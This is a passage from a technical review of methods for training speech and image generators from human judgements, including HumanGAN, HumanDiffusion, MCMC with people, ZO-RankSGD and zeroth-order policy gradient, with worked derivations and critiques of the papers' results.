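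This is reasonable evidence that the estimated gradients pointed toward higher ratings. The evidence is weaker for the paper's claim that the generator learned to represent the whole range of vowels people accept, because average naturalness would also rise if the vowels were all converging on the same point. The researchers also didn't train an ordinary GAN for comparison, but assumed that it would cover the same range as the real speakers' vowels.

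### Where the gradient fails

Suppose naturalness follows a bell curve around its peak, $D(x) = e^{-x^2/18}$, with a variance of 9, and a listener compares two vowels, one unit either side of the generator's current output. If that output is three units from the peak, the vowel nearer the peak has a naturalness of 0.80 and the other 0.41, a difference the listener can hear. At ten units from the peak, the values are 0.011 and 0.001. Both vowels sound dreadful, so the listener marks them as equal, and the answer contributes nothing to the gradient and gives the generator no information about which way to move.

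The difference also vanishes at the peak, because no small change to the vowel can raise its rating there. HumanGAN's objective pushes every vowel towards this single best-rated one, whatever random numbers it started from. This is called *mode collapse*, and better raters would not prevent it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that it happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and the search explores every possibility. The paper notes the same loss of variety in models that generate translations, summaries, dialogue and computer code.

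Fujii and colleagues report both failures, and they dealt with them by choosing the starting point. They re-initialised the generator at random until its vowels covered areas that the map showed as more natural. They write that they never used the map in training. The updates did not use it, but it determined which generator they started from. This limits how far the result generalises, because nobody could draw such a map for a realistic description of speech. With 10 cells along each feature, a map needs 100 cells for two features and 10 billion for ten. Training also has to stop before the generator collapses, and four updates may have been few enough to avoid this.

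The perturbation size $\sigma$ is also hard to choose. If it is very small, listeners hear no difference and the gradient vanishes everywhere. If it is very large, the estimate covers such a wide neighbourhood that it is a poor guide to the vowel at the centre. Fujii and colleagues tried several values and settled on 1, equal to the standard deviation of the real speakers, so the two vowels in a pair were about 2.5 standard deviations apart on average. How much this matters depends on the shape of $D$. Blurring a bell curve of variance 9 with $\sigma = 1$ widens it to a variance of 10, which is harmless. If people accepted only the range of real speech, with a variance of 1, the blur would double the variance.

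The number of questions is the number of updates times the number of vowels times the number of perturbations per vowel. To limit this number, the experiment used 42 weights and two of a possible 513 features. Salimans and colleagues expect estimators of this kind to scale poorly with the number of dimensions, although they stress that the difficulty of the underlying problem matters more than the size of the network.

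### Asking for a particular vowel

HumanGAN's generator produces vowels but can't produce a requested one. A speech synthesiser has to produce a given sentence, so its generator needs an input that specifies what to produce. *HumanACGAN* (Ueda, Fujii and colleagues, 2021) took a first step by adding a class label to the generator's input, using two Japanese vowels, /i/ and /e/.

Naturalness alone can't train such a generator, because a perfectly natural /e/ is the wrong answer to a request for /i/. Listeners therefore answered two questions about each pair of altered vowels: which one was more natural, and which one sounded more like the requested vowel. Each question gives its own gradient estimate, and the update uses a weighted sum,

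$$\hat g = \hat g_{\text{natural}} + \lambda\,\hat g_{\text{class}},$$

with $\lambda = 2$. If the naturalness estimate is (0.1, 0) and the class estimate is (−0.02, 0.1), the sum is (0.06, 0.2). The vowel moves mostly towards sounding like the requested one, while naturalness still has a say.

The listener judges only how well a sound passes as the requested vowel, so an ambiguous sound could score well for two different vowels. In an ordinary classifier, the vowels would compete because their probabilities must add up to 1. The researchers chose the weight on the listener's judgment empirically.

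The experiment had the same format as HumanGAN's. The generator made 50 vowels, 25 from each of two classes, and each vowel got 5 perturbations in each of 4 updates. This gave 1,000 pairs and, with two questions per pair, again 2,000 answers. The researchers used $\sigma = 2$, and their formula has the standard $2\sigma^2 R$ in the denominator.

Another 105 listeners had rated sounds across the plane beforehand, for naturalness and for acceptability as each vowel. The accepted range was wider than the range of real speakers on every resulting map, so the finding for /a/ also holds for two other vowels. After training, 160 listeners rated the results. Both naturalness and vowel acceptability had risen, for the vowels used in training and for new ones, though the paper again gives only box plots.

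The starting point mattered even more here. Ueda and colleagues re-initialised the generator until its vowels covered the better-rated areas and the two classes overlapped, so that training would have overlapping classes to separate. They state that collapse, vanishing gradients and the cost of scaling up all remain problems. HumanACGAN shows that asking people a second question can steer a generator between two classes. A synthesiser would need to handle far more sounds and the transitions between them.

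### Sampling instead of maximising

Stopping early doesn't remove the cause of mode collapse, which lies in the objective. To cover everything that people accept, the generator should instead sample from the human-acceptable distribution, $p(x) = D(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the normalising constant. *Langevin dynamics* is a procedure for drawing samples from such a distribution using only gradients. It starts from any point and repeats the step

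$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla\log p(x_t) + \epsilon\,r_t ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small step size and $r_t$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The first addition moves the point uphill and the second moves it at random. Since $\log p(x) = \log D(x) - \log Z$, and $Z$ doesn't depend on $x$, the gradient of $\log p$ equals the gradient of $\log D$, so nobody has to calculate $Z$. (The literature on diffusion models calls this gradient the "score", which has nothing to do with a rater's score.)

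To see where the points end up, imagine a large crowd of them on a line with density $q(x)$, all following this rule. The uphill moves produce a flow of points proportional to $\tfrac12\,q\,(\log p)'$. The random moves carry more points out of crowded places than into them, a flow of $-\tfrac12\,q'$. Because $q' = q\,(\log q)'$, the total flow is

$$\tfrac12\,q\,\big[(\log p)' - (\log q)'\big].$$

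The flow stops everywhere only if $\log q$ and $\log p$ have the same slope everywhere. Since both densities integrate to 1, this means $q = p$. If the points are packed too tightly around the peak, $\log q$ is steeper than $\log p$ and the net flow runs outwards. Without the random term, only the uphill flow is left. It stops only at mode collapse, when all the points have reached places where the slope of $p$ is zero, normally its peaks.

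The bell curve with variance 9 gives a simple check. The slope of its logarithm is $-x/9$, so each uphill move shrinks every $x$ by a factor of $1-\epsilon^2/18$. If the crowd's variance is $V$, the shrinkage reduces it by about $\epsilon^2 V/9$ per step, while the random moves add $\epsilon^2$. The two balance at $V = 9$, the variance of the bell curve. Maximisation has no random moves to offset the shrinkage, so $V$ falls towards 0.

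Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can aim at the same distribution. Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of target distribution from the choice of how to reach it. Penalised reinforcement learning trains a network to approximate the target, while methods such as Langevin dynamics sample from it directly.

### HumanDiffusion

In HumanDiffusion, Ueda and colleagues applied Langevin sampling to the vowel /a/. The method needs the gradient of $\log D$, which by the chain rule is

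$$\nabla\log D(x) = \frac{\nabla D(x)}{D(x)} .$$

HumanGAN had listeners compare two altered vowels, which gives only the numerator. If every vowel became 0.3 more natural, the comparisons would stay the same but the denominator would change. So this time listeners rated each of the two vowels separately, with sliders, which gives up the advantages of comparison.

The researchers took 100 real vowels and drew 3 points at random around each, with a standard deviation of 10, so many lay far outside the range of real speech. They generated 20 pairs of opposite perturbations for each point, with $\sigma = 1$. For the resulting 6,000 pairs, 150 listeners gave 12,000 ratings. At each of the 300 points, the researchers estimated $\nabla D$ with HumanGAN's formula and $D$ from the level of the ratings. They then trained a network with three hidden layers to predict both for any pair of features.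 Finally, they drew 200 vowels from the real-data distribution and ran 100,000 Langevin steps on them, using the gradients the network predicted.

The researchers needed two adjustments to make the sampling converge. First, they estimated $D$ from the 20 pairs of ratings using the mode, the most common value on a smoothed curve of the ratings, instead of the mean. They chose the mode because ratings can't go below 0 or above 1, so near either end they spread out on one side only, and the mean poorly reflects the typical answer. If 12 pairs average 0.9 and 8 average 0.1, the mean is 0.58 and the mode is about 0.9.

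This makes the method's samples favour vowels judged natural in the largest group of answers, even if many other answers differ. The gradient is still averaged over all the answers, so the numerator and denominator no longer describe quite the same function.

The second adjustment is a pull towards real speech. More than about 5 units from the centre, the listeners' answers gave a gradient of almost zero, the same failure that affects HumanGAN. A vowel that wandered out there would drift at random and never come back. Ueda and colleagues therefore altered the estimated gradient at each point:

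$$\nabla D(\hat x) \leftarrow \nabla D(\hat x) + b\,(\hat x - x_{\text{real}}),$$

where $x_{\text{real}}$ is the real vowel around which they had drawn the point $\hat x$. As printed, a positive $b$ does the opposite of what they intended, because $\hat x - x_{\text{real}}$ points away from the real vowel. Either $b$ was negative or the terms in the bracket belong the other way round. The paper's plots show arrows towards the centre after the correction, so the fault is probably only in the formula.

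### What the variance measures

The sampled vowels had variances of 9.2 and 8.9 in the two features, compared with 1 for real data, so their spread was about three times as wide in each direction. Forty listeners each rated the naturalness of 20 vowels, drawn from 200 real and 200 sampled ones, on a scale that runs to 100. The real vowels averaged 73 and the sampled ones 69. Each vowel got only two ratings on average, and the paper gives no margin of error for the difference. Still, this result is the best evidence in this line of work that people accept a much wider range of vowels than they produce.

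The variance is harder to interpret, because the pull towards real data also affects it. Suppose listeners found every vowel equally natural, at 0.5, and $b$ were −0.05. The listeners' gradient would be zero, and the pull alone would make the slope of $\log D$ about $-0.05x/0.5 = -0.1x$, which is the slope for a bell curve with a variance of 10. Doubling $b$ would give a variance of 5. The paper doesn't list $b$ among its settings, so readers can't tell how much of the variance of 9 came from listeners.

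The paper's reported step size of 0.0001 is also a problem. Over 100,000 steps, the random moves would add up to a typical displacement of $0.0001 \times \sqrt{100{,}000}$, or about 0.03, so vowels that began with a variance of 1 would still have a variance of about 1. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, write the random term as $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,r$ instead of $\epsilon\,r$. If the 0.0001 belongs to that version, the displacement is about 3.2, which is large enough. But then random movement alone would have raised the variance from 1 to 11, and a figure near 9 might partly reflect when the sampling stopped. Ueda and colleagues report that the distribution had converged after 10,000 steps, which fits neither reading, so a misprint seems likely.

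The ratings provide a rough check on the shape of $D$. If naturalness fell off as a two-dimensional bell curve with variance 9, vowels sampled in proportion to it would average half the peak value, while real speakers' vowels, which lie close to the centre, would average nine tenths of it. Since real vowels scored 73, the sampled ones should have scored about 40, but they scored 69. Either the accepted region is more like a plateau with a fairly sharp edge, or the sampler stayed further inside it than the theory requires. A plateau would fit well with gradients that vanish beyond 5 units. Listeners who avoid the bottom of the scale would also narrow the gap between the two scores.

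### The comparison with HumanGAN

Ueda and colleagues also trained a HumanGAN for comparison, and its samples collapsed to a small cluster while HumanDiffusion's spread out. To save the cost of listeners, they took the HumanGAN's gradients from the network they had trained for HumanDiffusion. They also used a much larger generator than the original HumanGAN had and trained it for 10,000 updates, whereas Fujii and colleagues had stopped after 4.

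This is a sensible test of the objective. Both methods followed gradients from the same network, one by climbing and the other by sampling, and they ended up where the mathematics predicts. The test doesn't show how HumanGAN performs with live listeners and early stopping, as Fujii and colleagues presented it. The network's gradients also included a pull towards real data, which the original HumanGAN lacked and which would itself draw vowels to the centre.

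HumanDiffusion doesn't require a well-chosen generator or a stopping rule, but it does require the pull, the mode, and a supply of real vowels to start from. The researchers report that sampling failed to converge without the pull and the mode. The paper's conclusion that HumanDiffusion works without the heuristics that HumanGAN needs therefore seems overstated.

HumanDiffusion effectively uses a reward model, whereas HumanGAN uses direct feedback. Once the 150 listeners had finished, a network trained to imitate them replaced them for every later query. This network has an advantage over the usual reward model because listeners rated the effects of small changes, and it learned to predict the gradient as well as the rating. Its predictions can still be wrong for vowels far from the ones people rated.

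With only two features, these methods are not strictly necessary, because anyone with the 96-listener map can sample the human-acceptable distribution by picking cells in proportion to their ratings. The experiments therefore test a principle in a setting simple enough to see whether it works.

HumanDiffusion could have trouble in settings more complex than a single vowel. Song and Ermon show that Langevin sampling gets the proportions wrong when a distribution has two separate regions, because the gradient within each region is the same whether that region holds a fifth of the probability or four fifths. They address this by learning gradients at several levels of added noise and sampling with the highest level first, where the noise fills the gap between the regions. HumanDiffusion uses a single level, so if people accepted two distinct kinds of voice and little in between, its samples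 would probably keep whatever proportions they started with.

### Work since 2023

All three vowel papers list scaling up as future work. No study published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have done this, either with more features or for a complete speech synthesiser, and the original two-feature tests remain the largest. Later research has taken up parts of the idea.

The most theoretically similar method is Zhang and Ying's, which perturbs the generator's weights instead of its outputs. They prove that it converges, though more slowly as the number of weights grows, and report experiments in which it outperformed standard methods. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reduces the computation needed for weight perturbations by building them from smaller matrices. This helps when a computer does the scoring, but it doesn't reduce the number of answers people have to give.

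*HERO* (2024) fine-tunes the image generator Stable Diffusion using feedback that a person gives during training. From each batch of pictures, the person selects the good ones and the best one. A small network learns a representation from these choices, and DDPO then updates the generator. Nobody compares slightly altered versions of the same picture, so there is no perceptual gradient. The method assumes that the generator can already produce pictures that match the prompt at least sometimes, and aims to make them more frequent.

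Speech research, where the idea began, now also uses reward models. *GSRM* (2026) trains one on 31,000 expert ratings of naturalness and reports that its scores agree with people's almost as well as people agree with one another. Those 31,000 ratings are only about two and a half times as many as HumanDiffusion collected for a single vowel with two features.

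## What can a generator learn when people only choose or rank?

HumanGAN's listeners rated how much more natural one vowel sounded than another, and larger differences moved the vowel further. Other methods ask people only to pick the better output, or to pick the best few and rank them. Depending on the method, these answers can be used to find one good output, map the range of outputs people accept, or train the generator itself.

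### Interactive evolution

In *interactive evolution*, a program shows a person a batch of candidates. The person picks favourites or scores the candidates, and the program alters and combines the favourites to make the next batch. Takagi's *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2001) surveys the field. People have used the method to compose melodies, design graphics and fit hearing aids.

The main problem is human fatigue, which typically limits a search to 10 or 20 candidates per batch and 10 to 20 batches, or at most about 400 judgements. In *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006) trained a program to predict the user's scores, so that the user had less to judge. They applied it to the design of a tiny mechanical resonator. The program was effectively a reward model, more than a decade before reward models became common for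 text and images.

*Preferential Bayesian optimisation* saves effort by selecting which pairs of outputs people compare. It fits a statistical model to the comparisons so far, estimating the hidden score of each possible output and how uncertain that estimate is. It then picks a pair whose comparison should help most, such as the current favourite and a promising but untested output. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, object that such methods lack strong guarantees and struggle when there are many numbers to adjust.

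### Choices as a sampler

Interactive evolution and Bayesian optimisation look for the best output. Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, used choices to draw samples from everything a person would accept. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of algorithms that draw samples from a distribution by moving step by step from one point to another. In this version, a person decides each step:

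1. The program holds a current object $x$ and makes a randomly altered version, $x^*$.
2. The person sees both, without knowing which is which, and chooses the one that better fits a category, such as "giraffe".
3. The chosen object becomes the current one, and the program repeats the procedure.

Suppose $p(x)$ describes how well an object fits the category, and the person chooses the altered version with probability

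$$\frac{p(x^*)}{p(x^*)+p(x)}.$$

Psychologists call this the *Luce choice rule*. It is the Bradley–Terry model with $\log p$ as the hidden score, and it matches a rule that statisticians already used to accept or reject steps in these algorithms.

To see why it works, imagine a large crowd of objects already distributed according to $p$. The flow from $x$ to $x^*$ is proportional to the number of objects at $x$ times the chance of moving, or

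$$p(x)\cdot\frac{p(x^*)}{p(x^*)+p(x)}.$$

Swapping $x$ and $x^*$ leaves this expression unchanged, so moves from $x$ to $x^*$ are as frequent as moves back, and the distribution doesn't change. If one vowel has a naturalness of 0.9 and another 0.3, a listener picks the first 75% of the time, and in the long run the program visits it three times as often as the second.

In principle, then, a program could use simple choices to sample the human-acceptable distribution that HumanDiffusion aimed for, with no sliders and no estimated gradient. But the samples depend on how consistently people choose. Sanborn and Griffiths account for this by replacing $p$ with $p^\gamma$ in the choice rule, so the program samples from a distribution proportional to $p^\gamma$. If $p$ is a bell curve with a variance of 9 and $\gamma = 2$, the samples have a variance of 4.5. The peaks stay in the right places, but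 the width depends on $\gamma$, which is unknown. The samples spread out because people's choices are partly random. A perfectly consistent rater would never accept a worse object, so the program would climb to a peak and stay there.

Sanborn and Griffiths tested the method on categories they had taught. They trained people to recognise farmed fish, whose heights followed a bell curve, and then asked them which of two fish came from the farm. Each person made about 240 choices, split between three sequences with different starting heights. The sampled fish matched the training fish well in average height, but their heights varied more. The researchers suggest that errors in perceiving height, or a $\gamma$ below 1, could explain the wider spread.

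These results come from 40 of the 50 people recruited. The researchers excluded eight people because their three sequences never crossed, which suggested that the sequences had not settled, and another because a sequence reached the edge of the allowed range. So the method sometimes failed even when only one number varied. The researchers also tried it on stick-figure animals described by nine numbers, and one participant's average giraffe, horse, cat and dog looked like the right animals. *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli* (Hsu, Martin and colleagues, 2019) adapted the procedure to large databases of images and texts.

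### Choosing a voice

*VoiceX* (Mertes, Withanage Don and colleagues, 2024) applied interactive evolution to speech. It uses VITS, a neural speech synthesiser that represents a speaker's voice by 256 numbers. To make the search manageable, the researchers reduced these to the 10 combinations that varied most among 110 real speakers.

A user hears two voices, at first a stereotypically male one and a stereotypically female one, and picks the one that fits better. The program keeps the winner and makes a challenger, by slightly altering the winner in 80% of rounds and by generating a random new voice in the other 20%. The random voices help the search move on from a voice that is better only than similar voices. The user stops when satisfied.

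Apart from the random new voices, this is the same procedure as Sanborn and Griffiths's. If users choose by something like the Luce rule, the search will keep moving among voices they find acceptable instead of converging on their favourite, and the final voice will depend partly on when they stop.

The researchers asked 65 people to create a voice with a particular personality, such as extroverted or emotionally stable. On average, they rated their success at 4.57 out of 5 and the quality of the voice at 4.32. They also filled in a standard personality questionnaire about the voice they had made, which gave a different picture:

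| Trait | Score when asked for more of it | Score when asked for less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.77 | 3.25 |
| Agreeableness | 3.60 | 3.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.38 | 3.28 |
| Neuroticism | 2.65 | 2.55 |
| Openness | 3.52 | 3.82 |

Only extraversion differed clearly in the right direction, and openness differed in the wrong one. Each score came from only six or seven people on average. Mertes and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may not suit voices, or that people may not know what most of these traits sound like. They argue that users' own satisfaction matters most for a personal voice. But people may be satisfied with a voice because they chose it, and the study had no comparison group that received random voices.

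### From a ranking to a direction

VoiceX uses each answer only to decide which voice survives. If the losing voice had a higher pitch, that hints that a lower pitch might be better, but the program doesn't use the hint. ZO-RankSGD, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, uses both winners and losers to estimate a direction of improvement. One update goes as follows:

1. The program draws $m$ random perturbations $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_m$, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. It adds each one, scaled by a small number $\mu$, to the current point $x$.
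2. A person sees the $m$ results and names the best $k$ in order.
3. The program lists every pair whose order this answer settles. The best output beats all the others, the second best beats all but one, and so on.
4. For each pair, it subtracts the loser's perturbation from the winner's, and it averages these differences.
5. It moves $x$ a little in the resulting direction.

If $E$ is the set of pairs $(i,j)$ in which $i$ ranks above $j$, the estimate is

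$$\hat g = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}(\xi_i-\xi_j), \qquad |E| = km-\frac{k(k+1)}{2}.$$

(The paper minimises a cost instead of raising a score, so its signs are reversed.)

For example, a program might perturb a vowel's two features in three ways: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1). A listener ranks them B, A, C, from best to worst. Subtracting the lower-ranked perturbation from the higher-ranked one in each pair gives B − A = (−1, 1), B − C = (1, 2) and A − C = (2, 1). These differences average (0.67, 1.33), so raising either feature should help, and raising the second should help more. If the listener had named only the best, the program would have used just the first two differences, and the estimate would have been (0, 1.5).

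HumanGAN's formula weights each perturbation by the strength of the answer. A ranking doesn't include strengths, so the estimate shows the direction in which the score rises but not how fast it rises. If the score changes linearly and the answers are correct, the average estimate from one comparison has a length of 1.13 whether the score rises quickly or slowly. The program therefore needs another way to decide how far to move. Tang and colleagues show the person the results of several step sizes alongside the current output and ask which is best. If the person picks the current output, none of the steps helped.

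Tang and colleagues prove that the smallest gradient found in $T$ updates shrinks at a rate of

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{d/T}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Halving this bound takes four times as many updates, and keeping it constant when $d$ doubles takes twice as many. The proof assumes a smooth score and error-free rankings. It also guarantees only that the search reaches somewhere flat. That could be a peak, but it could equally be a plateau of dreadful vowels, where HumanGAN also gets stuck.

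In the proof, the perturbations get smaller as the number of updates grows. In practice, Tang and colleagues advise shrinking them only to the smallest size that people can still notice.

### Ten in order or the best of a hundred

A full ranking of ten outputs gives 45 pairwise comparisons, and choosing the best of a hundred gives 99. The 99 comparisons don't necessarily give a better estimate of the person's preferences, because they all involve the same winner. If that output happens to have a brighter background than the others, all 99 comparisons favor brighter backgrounds, even if brightness had nothing to do with the person's choice.

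Tang and colleagues capture this in a bound on the estimate's average squared length:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2 \le \frac{2d}{|E|}+\frac{N(E)}{|E|^2}M_2+M_1.$$

More comparisons shrink the first term. In the second term, $N(E)/|E|^2$ is the share of pairs of comparisons that have an output in common, and $M_2$ measures how closely two such comparisons agree. This share is $720/45^2 = 0.36$ when people rank ten outputs and $9702/99^2 = 0.99$ when they pick only the best of a hundred. It would still be about 1 if they picked only the best of 1,000. The last term doesn't depend on how many outputs people rank.

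The overlap overstates the advantage, though. Tang and colleagues write that a ranking and a single comparison give the same estimate on average. This is true if people rank every output, but not if they name only the best few. The winner among a hundred is usually much further uphill than the winner of one pair, so the signal is stronger as well as the noise. Both can be calculated for a score that changes linearly, with correct answers:

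| | Ten in order | Best of a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 45 | 99 |
| Overlap | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Average movement uphill | 1.13 | 2.53 |
| Typical random movement in each irrelevant coordinate | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| Uphill movement divided by random movement | 2.8 | 2.5 |

Ranking ten outputs still gives a slightly more accurate direction than naming the best of a hundred. The larger practical advantage is that the person has to look at only ten outputs. Ranking ten also did better in the paper's simulations on two standard test functions. Tang and colleagues don't settle which combination of $m$ and $k$ would be best when human effort is also taken into account.

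The simulations also suggest that rankings alone are nearly as useful as exact values. With 100 coordinates and the same number of queries per update, ZO-RankSGD performed about as well as a similar method that used the exact values, and better than one that used separate pair comparisons. In these tests, a computer ranked the options using scores it could calculate. The paper also tests rankings with added errors, but its guarantee does not cover them.

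### Ranking images from a frozen generator

Tang and colleagues also tried their method on Stable Diffusion, using human rankings. They kept the generator's weights fixed and adjusted only the starting noise. With a suitable sampling procedure, the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture, and slightly different noise usually gives a similar one.

The user saw six pictures in each round. In some rounds, they ranked as many of the best as they liked, and the program estimated a direction from this ranking. In other rounds, they picked the best of the current picture, the top picture from the ranking round, and pictures made by moving different distances in that direction. A search took 10 to 20 rounds.

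The researchers did the ranking themselves. They compared the results with the starting pictures, and with pictures that the same algorithm had optimised for 50 rounds using the CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches its caption. In their examples, the human-guided search gave one figure more accurate fingers and eyes, and added orange juice that the prompt had asked for but the starting picture lacked. The pictures optimised for CLIP were sometimes worse than the starting pictures.

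These examples show that someone can steer a finished image generator with a few dozen quick judgements, but not how often this works, because the paper presents selected pictures and no ratings by independent people. The researchers who ranked the images also judged the results. CLIP is a weak comparison too, since it measures whether text and image match rather than whether people like the picture. A reward model such as ImageReward would have been a fairer test.

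It's also unclear how much the estimated direction contributed. A search involves looking at 60 to 120 pictures, six per round, and the program always keeps the best one so far. Someone who generated 120 unrelated pictures and chose the best would also see an improvement. The paper describes this kind of selection as common practice and uses it to choose the starting pictures, but doesn't compare the two approaches for the same number of pictures.

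The theorem gives little reason to expect convergence in so few rounds. The paper describes the noise as 576 numbers, so $\sqrt{d/T}$ is still 5.4 after 20 rounds. (Stable Diffusion normally uses 16,384 numbers for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, so 576 may be a mistake.) The bound leaves out constants, so a value of 5.4 doesn't mean the search must fail.

### Outputs, inputs and weights

The search gives the user a better picture but does not change the generator, so the next prompt starts from fresh noise and the user has to rank again. Tang and colleagues present this as a way to adapt a generator to a user on the spot, and suggest that the chosen pictures could later be used as training data.

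What a generator can learn depends on what the program perturbs. HumanGAN perturbs the *output*, and backpropagation turns the listeners' answers into changes to the weights. This works for a vowel with two features. But small random changes to a picture's pixels mostly add grain, so a person's comparison of two copies gives little information about how to improve the composition.

VoiceX and the Stable Diffusion test perturb the *latent input*, the numbers from which the generator makes its output. Each candidate is therefore a complete voice or picture, and people can recognise the differences between candidates. But the search can find only outputs that the generator could already make.

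Perturbing the *parameters* changes what the generator makes from every input, so an improvement lasts. Tang and colleagues did this for three simulated robots, whose controllers had between 18 and 108 parameters. A computer ranked five altered controllers at a time by reward, and ZO-RankSGD again performed about as well as a method that used the rewards themselves. This is harder with human raters because their answers vary and each generator produces both good and bad outputs, so a worse generator can easily win a single comparison.

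### Comparing two versions of the generator

Zhang and Ying designed zeroth-order policy gradient (ZPG) for this situation. Let $V(\theta)$ be the average hidden score of the outputs from a generator with parameters $\theta$. One update goes as follows:

1. The program picks a random direction $v$ of length 1 in the space of parameters, and makes a second generator with parameters $\theta+\mu v$.
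2. Each generator produces $N$ outputs, which the program pairs up.
3. $M$ people compare the two outputs in every pair.
4. For each pair, the program converts the share who preferred the second generator's output into a difference in hidden score. Under Bradley–Terry, a share $p$ gives $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. (It first moves shares very close to 0 or 1 slightly inwards, because unanimous answers would imply an infinite difference.)
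5. It averages the $N$ differences to get $\Delta$, an estimate of $V(\theta+\mu v)-V(\theta)$.
6. It changes the parameters by $\alpha\hat g$, where $\hat g = \frac{d}{\mu}\Delta\,v$ and $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

Suppose $N = 3$, and 60%, 73% and 40% of people prefer the second generator's output in the three pairs. The score differences are 0.41, 0.99 and −0.41, which average 0.33. The second generator seems better, so the parameters move towards it. If $\mu = 0.5$ and the learning rate is $1/d$, they move a distance of 0.33/0.5 = 0.66 in the direction $v$. The estimate $\hat g$ includes the factor $d$ because a random direction captures, on average, only $1/d$ of the gradient.

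Counting wins would be simpler, but it could favor a change that lowers the generator's average score. Suppose the altered generator's output is better by 0.5 in nine pairs and worse by 6 in the tenth. People prefer it 62% of the time in each of those nine pairs and almost never in the tenth, so it wins about 56% of all comparisons, but its average score is lower by 0.15. Step 4 recovers the size of each difference, provided that enough people judge each pair and the assumed preference model is right.

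### The cost of ZPG

Zhang and Ying prove that the average squared length of the gradient, at an update picked at random from the run, is at most of order

$$H\,\frac{d}{T}+d^2\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}}+H\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{N}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $T$ the number of updates, $N$ the number of output pairs per update, and $M$ the number of people who judge each pair. $H$ is the number of decisions that go into one output, such as choosing each word in a text.

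The first term scales with $d/T$, like the square of the ZO-RankSGD rate, so it falls as training continues. The second comes from estimating a population's preference from $M$ people, and the third from estimating a generator's average quality from $N$ outputs. More updates can't reduce either the second or the third. Neither appears in the ZO-RankSGD rate, because Tang and colleagues assume that someone can rank the points directly and without error.

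The number of answers needed rises steeply with the size of the generator. If $d$ doubles, keeping the three terms roughly constant takes twice as many updates, 16 times as many people per pair and 8 times as many pairs, or 256 times as many answers in total. Zhang and Ying therefore give the total number of answers as growing with $d^8$. This is an upper bound, so a real generator may need far fewer, but it doesn't show that the method is practical for a generator with millions of parameters. As with ZO-RankSGD, the search is only guaranteed to reach somewhere flat.

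The analysis gives another reason to avoid very small perturbations. The program divides the estimated difference by $\mu$, so a small $\mu$ magnifies every error in the people's answers.

### Tests in a simulated grid

Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a game with simulated raters. An agent starts in the centre of a grid of 25 squares and takes 20 steps, each up, down, left or right. About half the squares carry a random reward, which may be negative. Each move has a 40% chance of going in the opposite direction. The policy has 100 parameters, one for each action on each square.

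They compared ZPG and a variant that perturbs only some of the parameters at a time (ZBCPG) with three alternatives. One trains a reward model and then a policy with PPO, a standard policy gradient method. The others are DPO and online DPO, which replaces DPO's fixed reference model with the current policy. The table gives each final policy's average reward. The simulated raters followed either Bradley–Terry or a Weibull model, in which presentation order affects how easily raters notice the better output.

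| Simulated raters | ZPG | ZBCPG | Reward model and PPO | Online DPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 1,000 per pair | 1.94 | 1.91 | 1.80 | 1.71 | −4.13 |
| Weibull, 1,000 per pair | 2.13 | 1.90 | 1.72 | 1.69 | −4.25 |
| Weibull, 100 per pair | 2.02 | 2.16 | 1.63 | 1.69 | −4.22 |

ZPG beat the alternatives in all three tests, but mostly by small margins. The paper gives an uncertainty of about 0.09 for each figure, based on repeated evaluations of the final policies, which leaves out chance variation in training. That variation may be large. ZBCPG scored 0.26 higher with 100 raters than with 1,000, although fewer raters should not help, and this difference exceeds ZPG's lead of 0.14 over the reward model in the Bradley–Terry test. Zhang and Ying also report that their methods fluctuated more during training than the alternatives did, and more still with fewer raters.

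The set-up favoured ZPG in several ways. DPO's formula assumes that an action always has the same result, and Zhang and Ying added the reversed moves partly to expose this weakness. DPO's very poor result is therefore weak evidence about its performance on text, where choosing a word always adds that word. The reward model learned from half a million judged pairs, while ZPG used a million. PPO and DPO had a KL penalty, and ZPG didn't. In the Weibull tests, ZPG used the correct formula for the raters' behaviour, while the alternatives assumed Bradley–Terry. Nobody knows the exact formula for real people.

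The experiment's main lesson may be how many judgements ZPG needs. With 1,000 updates, 1,000 pairs per update and 1,000 raters per pair, it used a billion simulated judgements to train 100 parameters. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that needing so many answers may limit the method's practical use. They suggest reusing answers from earlier updates or replacing the human raters with an AI model. An AI rater could supply enough answers, but the generator would again be learning from an approximation of human judgement, which ZPG was meant to avoid.

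## Can preferences train a generator without a reward model or perturbations?

ZPG doesn't need a reward model, but it needs new human answers at every update. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither. It trains the generator on pairs of outputs that people have already compared, using an ordinary differentiable loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

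### The reward inside the generator

Write $c$ for the prompt and $x$ for the output. The derivation has four steps:

1. Start from the formula for the best generator under a KL penalty, with the normalising constant $Z(c)$ written out:

$$\pi^*(x|c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}.$$

Computing $Z(c)$ would mean summing over every possible output.

2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

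$$r(c,x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x|c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x|c)} + \beta\log Z(c).$$

3. Put this into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(c)$ appears in both rewards and cancels.

4. Nobody knows $\pi^*$, so replace it with the generator in training, $\pi_\theta$, and minimise the negative log-probability of the raters' choices:

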